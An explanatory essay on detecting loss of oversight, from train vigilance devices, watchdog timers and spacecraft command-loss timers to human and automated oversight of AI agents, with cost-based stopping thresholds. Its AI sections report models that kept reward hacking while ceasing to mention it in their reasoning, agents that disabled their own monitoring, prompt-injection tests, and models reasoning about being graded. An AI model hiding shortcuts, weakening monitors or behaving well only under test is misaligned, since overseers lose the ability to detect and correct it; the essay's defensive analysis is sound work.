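A default rule for lost oversight takes effect only if something detects the loss, and a failure report cannot travel over a broken link. In November 1961, Strategic Air Command discovered that its lines were dead when officers tried to use them. Engineers usually set up a signal that continues as long as everything works, and they treat its absence as the alarm.

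### Handles, pedals and alerters

The dead man's handle on electric trains is an early example. An old newspaper item, *Engine Safety Device*, explains that the driver must hold down a small button on the handle. If the driver lets go, the handle flies back to the off position and the train stops.

A safety pedal that detects only steady pressure can stay pressed after the driver is incapacitated. In January 2003, a train driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and the weight of the driver's legs apparently held the pedal down. The train derailed on a bend at nearly twice the speed limit, killing seven people.

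A vigilance device therefore requires the driver's input to change. According to Rail Cargo's *safety driving circuit or the dead mans handle*, the company's drivers stand on a pedal and briefly release it every 30 seconds. American locomotives use an alerter, which monitors controls that the driver operates anyway. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations definition in *49 CFR 229*, the alerter sounds and displays a series of alarms if none of these controls moves within a set time. If the driver still does nothing, the alerter applies the brakes and stops the train.

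The 2013 edition of the Code sets that time, to within ten seconds, at

t = 2,400 / v,

where t is in seconds and v is the track speed in miles per hour. This gives 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. Because speed multiplied by time is always 2,400, a train running at track speed covers the same distance in each case, two-thirds of a mile, before the alarms begin. The rule in effect limits how far a train can go without a sign of life from its driver, which matters more for safety than how long it goes.

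The Code also requires crews to test the alerter before departure by letting the time run out until the brakes come on. The alerter rarely has to act, so without this test it could be broken for months before anyone noticed.

### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer detects when a computer program has frozen. It is a small circuit that counts down from, say, one second, and the program restarts the count each time it completes its main loop. If the program freezes, the count reaches zero, and the circuit restarts the processor or switches its outputs to a safe setting. The circuit needs its own clock because a frozen program can't detect that it has frozen.

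Programmers can easily put the watchdog's reset in the wrong place. A background routine, for example, may keep resetting the watchdog after the main program has stopped. The reset should therefore come from the part of the program that does the important work, preferably after checking that its results make sense. Some watchdogs also trip when a reset comes too early, which catches a program stuck in a short loop that includes the reset instruction.

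Restarting clears a temporary fault but not a permanent one. In 1997 the Mars Pathfinder lander restarted repeatedly because a minor task kept a more important one from meeting its deadline. The restarts stopped only after engineers found the programming mistake and sent a correction to Mars.

A watchdog detects a broken controller, but it can't detect a loss of oversight, because a healthy controller keeps resetting its watchdog on time even when nobody is overseeing it. Detecting that loss requires a regular signal from the overseers.

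### Three misses or five

That signal is usually a heartbeat. Suppose a control centre sends each machine a heartbeat every second, the network loses 1% of them independently, and a machine stops after three misses in a row. A false stop then requires one heartbeat that arrives followed by three that do not. With a loss probability p and a limit of k misses, the number of false stops per machine per day is about

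86,400 × (1 − p) × p^k,

because a day has 86,400 seconds. For p = 0.01 and k = 3, this gives 0.086.

| Misses before stopping | False stops per machine per day | False stops per day in a fleet of 1,000 | Longest undetected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 | About 8,600 | 2 s |
| 3 | 0.086 | 86 | 3 s |
| 4 | 0.00086 | 0.86 | 4 s |
| 5 | 0.0000086 | 0.0086 (one in about four months) | 5 s |

The owner of a single machine might accept three misses, which means one false stop every 12 days. Five looks much better for the operator of a large fleet, but a real loss then goes undetected for two more seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers another 60 metres in that time, so if it brakes at 3 m/s², it stops 300 metres from where it lost the link instead of 240.

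False stops increase sharply as the link gets worse. If the network loses 5% of messages instead of 1%, the three-miss rule produces 120 times as many false stops, or about ten per machine per day.

If the network lost each message independently, sending heartbeats more often would allow both faster reactions and fewer false stops. With five heartbeats a second and a limit of five misses, a machine would react within one second, and the whole fleet would have a false stop only about every 23 days. But messages a fifth of a second apart usually meet the same network conditions, so their losses are usually not independent.

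### Losses that come in bursts

A radio link tends to lose many messages in a row, for instance when a car enters a tunnel or a phone mast is overloaded. Suppose the network still loses 1% of messages overall, but after each lost message the next one has an 80% chance of being lost too. The average burst then lasts five seconds, and each machine has about 173 bursts a day. Of these, 64% (0.8²) last at least three messages, so the machine stops 111 times a day instead of 0.086 times. Raising the limit to five misses still leaves 71 stops a day. The machine would have to wait for about 35 misses to get back to the original rate.

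A burst of lost messages does interrupt oversight, since a command to stop would not arrive either. But the overseers are still at work and will be back in contact within seconds, so stopping in the middle of traffic would rarely be worthwhile.

Engineers should therefore base the limit on recordings of how long gaps on the real link last. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes "persistence filters", which count consecutive signs of a fault so that a passing disturbance does not trigger a response. Such a filter works only if it lasts longer than the disturbances it should ignore.

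Bursts also affect neighbouring machines together, so a day's 86 false stops may all happen at once around one failed phone mast.

*Robust Failure Detection Architecture for Large Scale Distributed Systems* (2009) points out that a fixed timeout cannot adjust to changing conditions, and that a timeout that is long for one system may be very short for another. It mentions a protocol that sets the timeout from the longest interval observed between heartbeats. An accrual detector gives a degree of suspicion instead of a yes or no. With one, a car could slow down at a low level of suspicion and pull over at a higher one.

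An adaptive timeout gets longer as the link gets worse, so a moving machine may reach an obstacle before it detects that the link is broken. The designer still has to calculate the longest delay that leaves room for a safe stop and cap the timeout there.

### Command-loss timers on spacecraft

Spacecraft wait for days or weeks instead of seconds. Cassini carried a timer that counted down from a preset value, usually several days, and started again whenever the spacecraft received a command. If it reached zero, the software assumed that the spacecraft could no longer receive commands. According to Morgan, it then took the following steps:

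1. It put the spacecraft into safe mode and waited 15 hours for controllers on Earth to make contact.
2. It swapped radio units and antennas in stages, with a wait of five to seven hours after each stage.
3. If nothing had worked, it switched to the second main computer and began again.

Any valid command ended the sequence. Morgan notes that other fault responses eventually disable themselves, so a false alarm cannot keep them running forever. The command-loss response is the exception, which makes sense because controllers cannot rescue a spacecraft that has stopped trying to receive their commands.

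The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Fault Protection* (1995) says that outside critical events, the aim is to reach a "safe, commandable state". "Commandable" is a useful addition because a parked robotaxi that switches off its modem to save power may be safe, but its overseers can't regain contact with it.

Each Voyager probe has a timer that expires after six weeks without a reset. Matsumoto (2016), in *Voyager Interstellar Mission*, explains that controllers try to reset it every week, depending on antenna availability, and usually don't listen for a confirmation. It therefore takes roughly six failures in a row for the timer to expire. If each reset had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, the chance of six failures in a row would be one in a million. But only the Australian station can reach Voyager 2, so a single long repair there could cause all six failures.

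When the timer expires, the software tries the spare receiving equipment in turn. If four rounds fail, it starts a stored program called the backup mission load. NASA's *Voyager Telecommunication* says this program would keep making observations and sending data to Earth until the spacecraft stopped working. Continuing to operate is a reasonable default for a probe so far from anything it could harm. When Matsumoto wrote, neither spacecraft had needed the program.

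A command-loss timer cannot show which end of the link has failed. NASA acknowledges that the timer also expires if somebody on the ground forgets to send the reset. Histories of Voyager 2 say this happened in 1978, when its controllers were busy with Voyager 1. On 6 April the software switched from the main receiver to the backup, which turned out to have a failed component. Controllers switched back to the main receiver, but it soon failed too, and they could no longer command the spacecraft. Seven days later the software returned to the damaged backup, and the mission has depended on it ever since. This receiver picks up a band only about 100 hertz wide, compared with 100,000 for a healthy one, and a temperature change of a quarter of a degree shifts the band by its full width.

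If the histories are right, a false alarm took Voyager 2 off a working receiver, and the same automatic response later saved the mission.

A timeout also has to allow for how quickly the operators can respond. When Matsumoto wrote, a round-trip signal to Voyager 1 would soon take nearly 39 hours, and the staff had shrunk from around 50 to 12. The team had therefore increased the delay from 2 days to 30 for another automatic response, which turns the spacecraft towards the Sun.

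### Slow or dead

Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if a network has no upper limit on how long a message can take, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that its computers reach agreement when even one of them may crash. *AllConcur* (2016) explains that this is because a failed computer cannot be distinguished from a slow one. The next heartbeat may still be on its way, however long a machine has waited.

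Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg asked in 1996 how much information about crashes would be enough to make agreement possible. They introduced the failure detector, a component that lists the processes it presumes to have crashed and may later take some of them off the list again. They judged it by two properties:

- completeness: every process that crashes eventually goes on the list and stays there;
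- accuracy: processes that are still working stay off the list.

Completeness and accuracy are each trivial to achieve alone, since a detector can be complete by listing every process as failed or accurate by listing none. When the monitored process is an overseer, an incomplete detector misses some losses of oversight, and an inaccurate one stops the system while the overseer is still present. Heartbeats easily provide completeness because a crashed sender stops sending them. But *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) states that accuracy can never be guaranteed when delays are unlimited.

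Chandra and Toueg found that a group can function with a surprisingly inaccurate failure detector. If most of the processes keep working, it is enough that every crashed process is eventually listed and that, from some moment on, at least one working process is never wrongly listed. *Asynchronous Implementation of Failure Detectors with partial connectivity and unknown participants* calls such detectors "eventually strong".

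In practice, message delays usually have a limit, and timeouts rely on this. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes a simple detector that sends a test message from time to time and treats the other side as crashed if no reply arrives within twice the longest round trip so far. If messages are never lost and some maximum delay exists, even an unknown one, the detector eventually lists all the crashed processes and no others.

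False alarms are few, because each one requires a reply that takes more than twice as long as any before it, which more than doubles the longest recorded round trip. If that record starts at 0.2 seconds and the true maximum is 10 seconds, there can be at most five false alarms. However, a single exceptionally slow reply delays all later detection. The timeout can reach 20 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 600 metres.

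Designers can also build a system so that a wrong guess causes only a delay. *Quality of Service of an Asynchronous Crash-Recovery Leader Election Algorithm* (2017) describes this approach, in which a system must stay safe even when messages arrive late but needs to make progress only when they arrive on time. This suits a database or an agent translating product descriptions overnight, because either can pause without doing harm, but a moving car or aircraft cannot simply pause.

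### The two generals

Even when both sides are working, they cannot be certain of a joint plan if their messages can get lost. In the standard illustration, two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy town. They win only if both attack at the same time, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send. The first general proposes an attack at dawn but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation, but needs to know that it arrived too. If the first general confirms receipt, the first general is again unsure whether the latest message arrived.

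No number of messages solves the problem. Suppose some plan worked, and take the one that uses the fewest messages. Whoever sends the last message cannot know whether it arrived, and so has to attack either way. The other general must also attack either way, since attacking alone means defeat. The last message therefore makes no difference and the generals could leave it out, which contradicts the assumption that the plan used the fewest.

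Engineers can often avoid the problem by making sure only one side needs to be certain. Suppose a remote operator wants a robotaxi to stay parked while a repair crew works in front of it. The operator sends the crew only after the car has confirmed the order. The car does not need to know whether its confirmation arrived, because it stays parked until it receives an all-clear.

If the operator can't reach the car, a clock can replace the missing confirmation. Under what computer scientists call a lease, the operator gives permission for a limited period and keeps renewing it. Suppose the last permission runs until ten seconds past noon, the two clocks agree to within half a second, and the car needs ten seconds to brake. By 20.5 seconds past noon, the operator can assume that the car has stopped, even without a message from it, provided that its timer and brakes work. The drawback, as with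 heartbeats, is that the car also stops if the operator is there but the renewals get lost.

### Behind the heartbeat

A heartbeat shows that its sender could transmit and that the path in one direction worked a moment ago. In July 2023, controllers mistakenly turned Voyager 2's antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. Butler Eagle's *NASA hears signal from Voyager 2 spacecraft after mistakenly cutting contact* reports that ground antennas later picked up a "heartbeat signal", which meant the probe was operating. Controllers still had to turn the antenna back toward Earth. Full communication resumed on 4 August, according to Michigan Public's *After a 12.3 billion-mile 'shout,' NASA regains full contact with Voyager 2* (2023).

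To test both directions of the link, each side can include in its heartbeat the number of the last heartbeat it received from the other. But a server may send heartbeats whether or not an operator is present. If Waymo's account of the San Francisco blackout is right, heartbeats between its cars and servers could have continued normally all afternoon while requests for help piled up. Timing how long each request waited for an answer would have revealed the backlog.

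The control centre can require a person to press a button before it sends each heartbeat, as a train driver does with a pedal. This shows that somebody is present, but people can press a button out of habit, and even an attentive operator may not understand what the machine is doing. A heartbeat also does not prove that its sender has the authority to oversee the machine. A cryptographic signature makes forgery harder, but a dismissed employee whose key has not been revoked can still send valid heartbeats.

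## When oversight fails although the link works

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape for more than two hours. A control panel light had gone out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed. It meant only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The panel was working as designed, so no alarm warned the operators that they could not see the valve's actual state.

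Oversight of an AI system can fail in the same way. Heartbeats keep arriving even when a reviewer has stopped reading, a monitor is checking the wrong records, the system does part of its work unmonitored, or the system takes orders from someone with no right to give them. All four are missed losses, so the default rule never takes effect.

### Reviewers who stop reading

Until recently, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code normally asked its user for permission before running a command. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does not prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, which suggests that they read the plans more closely than the commands. Anthropic's engineers call the problem "approval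 fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers' own files were not at stake, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, but they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of the requests with an automated checker. That checker blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that it would have let through, so adding a human reviewer behind the checker would have raised the total to 89.6%.

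People also miss mistakes that are harder to spot, often while confident that the work is correct. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied checks did not reveal. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they missed 43 of 71 of these errors. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

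A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after one whose checks had failed, but in 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Better training alone is unlikely to solve this, judging by older research on pilots and other operators. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found complacency in experts as well as beginners, mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Simple practice does not cure it. Expertise still helps with checking. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers caught 57% of the hidden errors and beginners 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who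 rarely did.

Making the system more reliable can make its overseers less watchful. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours, and that operators tend to overtrust systems that fail once in 10 million hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people lose the skills needed to oversee a task when they stop doing it themselves. Agents can also produce work faster than anyone can review it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets past review.

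A computer cannot easily tell whether a reviewer is paying attention. In the programming study, participants who caught an error spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed one, presumably because they were reading and thinking. A locomotive-style alerter, whose timer resets whenever the operator touches a control, would have sounded most often for the careful reviewers. Heart rate and eye movements were not reliable signs of good checking either.

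### Records that no longer match behaviour

An automated monitor does not get tired, but it can check only what it receives. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use a second model to check this text for problems such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut without doing the task properly. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that reading the reasoning can reveal far more reward hacking than watching the model's actions and outputs alone. It also found that a weaker model could monitor a stronger one.

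Developers can use the monitor's findings to train the model, penalising it when it writes about cheating. In OpenAI's experiments, a moderate amount of this training improved behaviour, but with heavier training the models kept cheating and stopped writing about it.

Google described a case of its own when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. In a small training run, unconnected to any model it sells, a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally been able to reach the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

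| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model was probably cheating more. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, there were 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start, and the silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459.

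In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

The reasoning was still useful because it mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks. But Google could measure the share it left out only because it also examined the solutions. An operator who reads only the reasoning cannot notice the change. Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that audits of past errors work only if the auditing procedure can establish what happened.

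### Work outside the monitor's view

Users and companies often reduce a monitor's coverage for convenience. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved certain commands automatically, and many of these rules were much broader than they looked. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost everything, because the agent can write a program that does the same thing as a forbidden command. Anthropic's automated checker suspends such rules while it runs.

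Suppose a checker catches 89% of dangerous commands when it runs, but runs in only three-quarters of sessions. If dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, it catches about 67% of them overall. The real figure could be lower, because people may switch off the checks for long, complicated jobs, where more can go wrong.

If the checker logs only the commands it examines, the log will not show the ones it missed. A company therefore has to compare the log with an independent record of what the agent did, such as the list of changes in a database.

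The system can also weaken its own supervision. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Orders without authority

A software agent reads web pages, emails and files as it works, and any of these may contain text that looks like an instruction. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants such text hoping the agent will follow it. If it does, the attacker is choosing the agent's actions, even though the user is still there and could stop the agent at any time.

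Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test this in July 2026 with 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automated checking. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with a comparable checker and 19.03% of the time without one. OpenAI has since released a new version of its checker.

The testers tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who tunes them against a current one may do better. The tests also do not cover orders from a stolen account. The checker might find nothing wrong with such orders, because it tests whether actions match what the user wants.

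### Hidden faults and proof tests

Engineers who design emergency equipment have long dealt with failures that nobody notices. A shutdown valve in a chemical plant may stay open for years. If it jams, the plant runs as usual until an emergency, when the valve does not close.

They therefore divide dangerous failures into detected and undetected ones. The equipment's own checks reveal a detected failure, such as a broken wire, more or less immediately. An undetected one stays hidden until somebody tests the equipment or needs it. The share of dangerous failures that the automatic checks reveal is called the diagnostic coverage:

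DC = λ_D / (λ_D + λ_U),

where λ_D and λ_U are the rates of detected and undetected dangerous failures per hour.

For undetected failures, technicians rely on proof tests. They trigger the safety function on purpose, see whether it works, and repair it if it does not. Suppose the equipment suffers undetected failures at a rate λ and technicians test it every τ hours. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λτ, provided that this number is small. The failure is equally likely to happen at any time in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. The equipment is therefore out of action without anyone knowing for a fraction of the time equal to about

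λτ/2.

If λ is 0.00001 per hour, or one failure in roughly 11 years, monthly tests (τ = 720 hours) give a result of 0.00001 × 720/2 = 0.0036. Yearly tests (τ = 8,760 hours) give 0.044. Automatic checks that reveal 90% of the failures reduce λ, and with it the result, to a tenth.

| Interval between proof tests | No automatic checks | Automatic checks reveal 90% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.0036 (about 1.3 days a year) | 0.00036 |
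| One year | 0.044 (about 16 days a year) | 0.0044 |

If emergencies arise twice a year, equipment with no automatic checks will fail to respond about once every 11 years if it is tested yearly, and about once every 140 years if it is tested monthly. The calculation assumes that emergencies are unrelated to the hidden fault, which is reasonable for a rusty valve. But an AI agent that weakens its monitor may be about to do something the monitor would have stopped.

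### Planted cases

A proof test of AI oversight would give the people or monitors on duty an action that is known to be one they should stop, and check whether they stop it. Airports already test security screeners this way. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. Anthropic's experiment used the same method. Each dangerous command appeared among ordinary requests, and approving it did no harm.

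The test has to cover the intervention as well as the reviewer's judgement. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) explains that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A test that ends when the reviewer clicks "reject" doesn't check whether the intervention works. A better test would let a harmless process run until the rejection stopped it, as a locomotive crew tests an alerter by waiting for the brakes to come on.

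Other planted cases could test for the other hidden failures. A planted solution that cheats, with no mention of the cheating in the written reasoning, would show whether a monitor relies too heavily on that reasoning. A company could find gaps in coverage by performing a harmless marked action with each of the agent's tools and checking which actions the monitor reports. It could also send the agent an instruction from an account with no authority and check that the agent refuses it.

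A company should plant such cases much more often than it would test a valve, because human attention lapses far more often than a valve jams. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer loses concentration once every four hours on average and regains it only when a planted case exposes the lapse. With a case every half hour, λτ/2 = 0.25 × 0.5/2, so the reviewer is inattentive about 6% of the time. Monthly tests would be too infrequent to help. The formula also assumes that oversight works immediately after each test. That is optimistic, since testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

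Telling people what they missed may help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of hidden errors they caught rose from 28% to 51% in the second half of the study. Some of the improvement may be due to familiarity with the tasks.

Stopping a few planted cases is weak evidence that a reviewer is reliable. If a reviewer stops all n planted cases, we can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 3/n. To show a miss rate below 1%, a reviewer would have to stop 300 cases in a row, which would take 150 working days at two a day. A company can reach 300 sooner by pooling results from many reviewers, but that measures the team's average miss rate and gives little information about whether the person on duty is paying attention.

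### When someone recognises the test

The arithmetic has assumed that a proof test finds every hidden failure. Suppose instead that monthly tests find 90% of them and the rest stay hidden for the equipment's ten-year life. With the same failure rate as before, the average fraction of time out of action is

0.9 × 0.0036 + 0.1 × 0.00001 × 87,600/2 ≈ 0.047.

This is slightly worse than a complete test once a year. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so daily tests would barely improve the result.

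A test of AI oversight cannot find failures that disappear whenever someone recognises the test. A reviewer may learn what planted commands look like and pay attention only to those. Companies can make planted commands harder to recognise by basing them on real incidents and varying when they appear.

An AI system that recognises a test can spoil it only if the test depends on the system's behaviour. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's checker by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The test did not require the agent to misbehave, so the agent could not spoil it by behaving well. However, people had to invent the attacks, and a system that really was misbehaving might do something they had not thought of.

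Testing whether the system itself will obey a stop command, or leave a tempting shortcut alone, is different from testing a valve. If a system behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it will pass every time, and more tests of the same kind will not expose the problem. Researchers at OpenAI found that their models increasingly reasoned about how someone might be grading or overseeing them, which they call "metagaming". They warn that this reasoning may not stay legible in what the models write. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a valve, although this does not mean that the models behave worse when they think nobody is testing them.

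### Running only on fresh evidence

A designer can also reverse the default rule. Instead of running until something reports a loss of oversight, the system then runs only while there is fresh positive evidence that oversight works. Each kind of evidence has a maximum age. If the last successful check of type i was at time s_i and its result is valid for a period T_i, the system may continue at time t only if

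t − s_i < T_i for every i.

For a coding agent, the rule might look like this:

| What has to work | Evidence | Valid for | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's attention | The reviewer stopped a planted dangerous command | 50 requests | The reviewer recognised the planted command |
| The monitor's judgement | The monitor flagged a planted shortcut that the reasoning did not mention | One day | Real shortcuts look different |
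| Coverage | The monitor reported a marked action from every tool | One day, or until the agent gets a new tool | The agent has a route that nobody listed |
| Authority | The user confirmed the task through a second channel | One task | A thief controls both channels |

When any of this evidence expires, the agent can fall back to reading and drafting until someone renews the evidence. A reviewer who has stopped reading will eventually miss a planted test command, and the agent then loses its permission to act even though the link still works. It also loses permission if someone disconnects a monitor and the next check fails.

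Because the rule treats missing evidence as a loss of oversight, it will also cause false stops. If each of the four kinds of evidence is wrongly missing 1% of the time, independently of the others, the agent is restricted about 4% of the time.

*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describes how some cars already apply a version of the rule by disengaging driving assistance if the monitoring system detects that the driver has become complacent. But if the system judges attention by force on the steering wheel, drivers can fake it by placing an object on the wheel. The quality of the evidence therefore matters as much as its age, and stopping a planted command at least shows that a reviewer has done part of the job.

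Even good evidence that an overseer is alert does not protect a system if someone has deceived the overseer. The Stuxnet malware sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges by changing their speed while it replayed recordings of normal readings. Alert operators with full authority could have checked those readings every hour and renewed the permission to run each time. A planted test case could expose the deception only if it passed through the sensors and connections that the malware controlled, and even then the malware might let it through and stay hidden.

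Planted commands also do not protect against a corrupt reviewer, who can stop every one of them and still approve the one real attack that someone has paid for. A thief who has taken over the reviewer's account can do the same after working conscientiously for a week. In both cases the evidence that someone is paying attention is recent and, in a sense, correct.

Designers can make it harder for an attacker to deceive a reviewer by taking evidence from people and instruments that the attacker would have to corrupt separately. For instance, a company might compare an agent's payment records with statements that its accountant gets directly from the bank. Designers can also set limits that do not depend on the evidence, such as a daily spending cap that no single reviewer can raise. If a reviewer mistakenly approves payments to a thief, the agent can still send money, but only up to the cap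 each day.

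## Choosing the default from error rates and costs

Every method of detecting a loss of oversight makes mistakes, so a designer has to decide how much evidence is enough to stop the system. The same decision arises with escalators. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had once worried more about unnecessary stops. It avoided publicising its buttons because pranksters might press them and make riders fall, and it ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

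### Two ways to be wrong

A system can stop or continue, and oversight can be intact or lost, so there are four combinations:

| | Oversight is intact | Oversight is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The system stops | False stop: costs Cs more than continuing | Right decision |
| The system continues | Right decision | Unsupervised operation: costs Cc more than stopping |

Cs and Cc are net costs, because even the right decision can be expensive. Stopping delays the work even when oversight really is lost, so Cc is the harm from continuing minus the cost of stopping. Cc is also an average, since most unsupervised periods end without an accident. If one such period in 1,000 causes $1 million in damage, the average damage is $1,000 per period. If stopping would have cost $50, Cc is $950.

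Let p be the probability that oversight is lost, given all the available evidence. Stopping is wrong with probability 1 − p, so on average it costs (1 − p)Cs more than the right decision. Continuing is wrong with probability p and costs pCc more. The system should therefore stop when

pCc > (1 − p)Cs, or p > Cs / (Cs + Cc).

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If continuing without oversight is 10 times as harmful as a false stop, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If continuing is 1,000 times as harmful, the threshold is about 0.1%.

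The formula works only if both costs are positive. During Cassini's engine burn at Saturn, stopping would have been worse than continuing, even with no contact. That made Cc negative, so no evidence of a broken link could have justified a stop.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose oversight is lost in 1 of every 10,000 periods, and an alarm catches 99% of these losses but also rings in 1% of normal periods. A million periods then include 100 losses, and the alarm rings for 99 of them. It also rings in 9,999 of the 999,900 normal periods. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, so when the alarm rings, there is about a 1% chance that oversight has been lost.

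The share of losses that trigger the alarm is very different here from the share of alarms that signal a real loss, because normal periods are so much more common than losses. Many people would guess 99% because they confuse the two.

If continuing is 1,000 times as costly as a false stop, the system should stop at each alarm, even though about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. If it is only 10 times as costly, the system should carry on. The totals for a million periods confirm this, with the cost of one false stop as the unit:

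| Rule | Continuing costs 10 times as much | Continuing costs 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Stop at every alarm | 10,009 | 10,999 |

In the middle column, a system that obeys this alarm does ten times worse than one without it. The two do equally well when continuing is about 101 times as bad as a false stop.

The least reliable number in this calculation is usually the rate of losses. Records tend to understate it because unnoticed losses are never logged. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would mean a 9% chance of a loss instead of 1%. The rate also changes with circumstances. Broken links are much more common during a regional power cut, so a missed heartbeat is more likely to mean a real loss then than on an ordinary day.

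### Combining alarms

Using two alarms instead of one reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, just as requiring two officers to agree on a missile launch does. Using three can reduce both. The table assumes that each alarm misses 1% of losses of oversight, rings falsely in 1% of normal periods, and makes its mistakes independently of the others. As before, oversight is lost in 1 of 10,000 periods.

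| The system stops if | Missed losses | False stops | Chance that oversight is lost when the system stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only alarm rings | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two rings | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.5% |
| Both of two ring | 1.99% | 0.01% | 49.5% |
| At least two of three ring | 0.03% | 0.03% | 25% |

Which of these rules is best depends on the ratio of Cc to Cs. Stopping only when both of two alarms ring is best if continuing is up to about 100 times as bad as a false stop. Stopping when two of three ring is best from there up to a ratio of about a million. Above that, it is best to stop when either of two alarms rings.

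These results assume that the alarms make mistakes independently, as the results for redundant computers did. If the three alarms share a tenth of their mistakes, perhaps because they use the same network, the rate of false stops under the two-of-three rule rises from 0.03% to 0.12%. The chance that oversight is lost when two alarms ring drops from 25% to about 7%. This is below a threshold of 9%, so two alarms should no longer stop a system with that threshold.

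Voting also makes sense only among alarms that detect the same kind of loss. A missing heartbeat indicates a dead link, while a reviewer's failure to stop a planted command indicates inattention. A system that required both before stopping would miss most dead links and most inattentive reviewers. Each kind of loss therefore needs its own group of alarms, and the system should stop when any group detects a loss. Each group adds false stops. With four independent groups of three alarms, each voting two of three, the system stops falsely in about 0.12% of periods.

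### Responding in stages

A designer can often have the system respond in stages. It can first suspend irreversible actions, then reduce the scope of its work, and stop only if the evidence that oversight has been lost becomes stronger. Each stage needs its own threshold because the consequences of an error differ from stage to stage.

Take the agent that looks after customer accounts, with invented costs. The interruption costs the same whether or not oversight is lost.

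| Response | Cost of the interruption | Average harm if oversight is lost | Worthwhile if the probability of loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue in full | 0 | 1,000 | |
| Suspend irreversible actions | 1 | 200 | 0.125% |
| Only read and draft | 5 | 50 | 2.7% |
| Stop | 20 | 0 | 30% |

Moving from suspended actions to reading and drafting costs 4 more and prevents harm of 150 if oversight is lost, so it is worthwhile when the probability that oversight is lost is above 4/150, or 2.7%. The same calculation gives the other thresholds.

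A single alarm (a 1% chance of loss) now justifies suspending irreversible actions. Two of three independent alarms justify limiting the agent to reading and drafting, and two alarms under the "both" rule justify a stop. If the agent could only stop or continue in full, the threshold for stopping would be 20/1,000, or 2%, and a single alarm would have no effect.

A system can often suspend an irreversible action by delaying the moment it becomes final. Perez suggests holding transfers before settlement, keeping deleted files recoverable, and holding messages for release. If the alarm was false, a person releases the queue and customers have lost some time. The delay can itself be dangerous, such as when a held message is a warning to a patient, and Perez would make exceptions for such cases.

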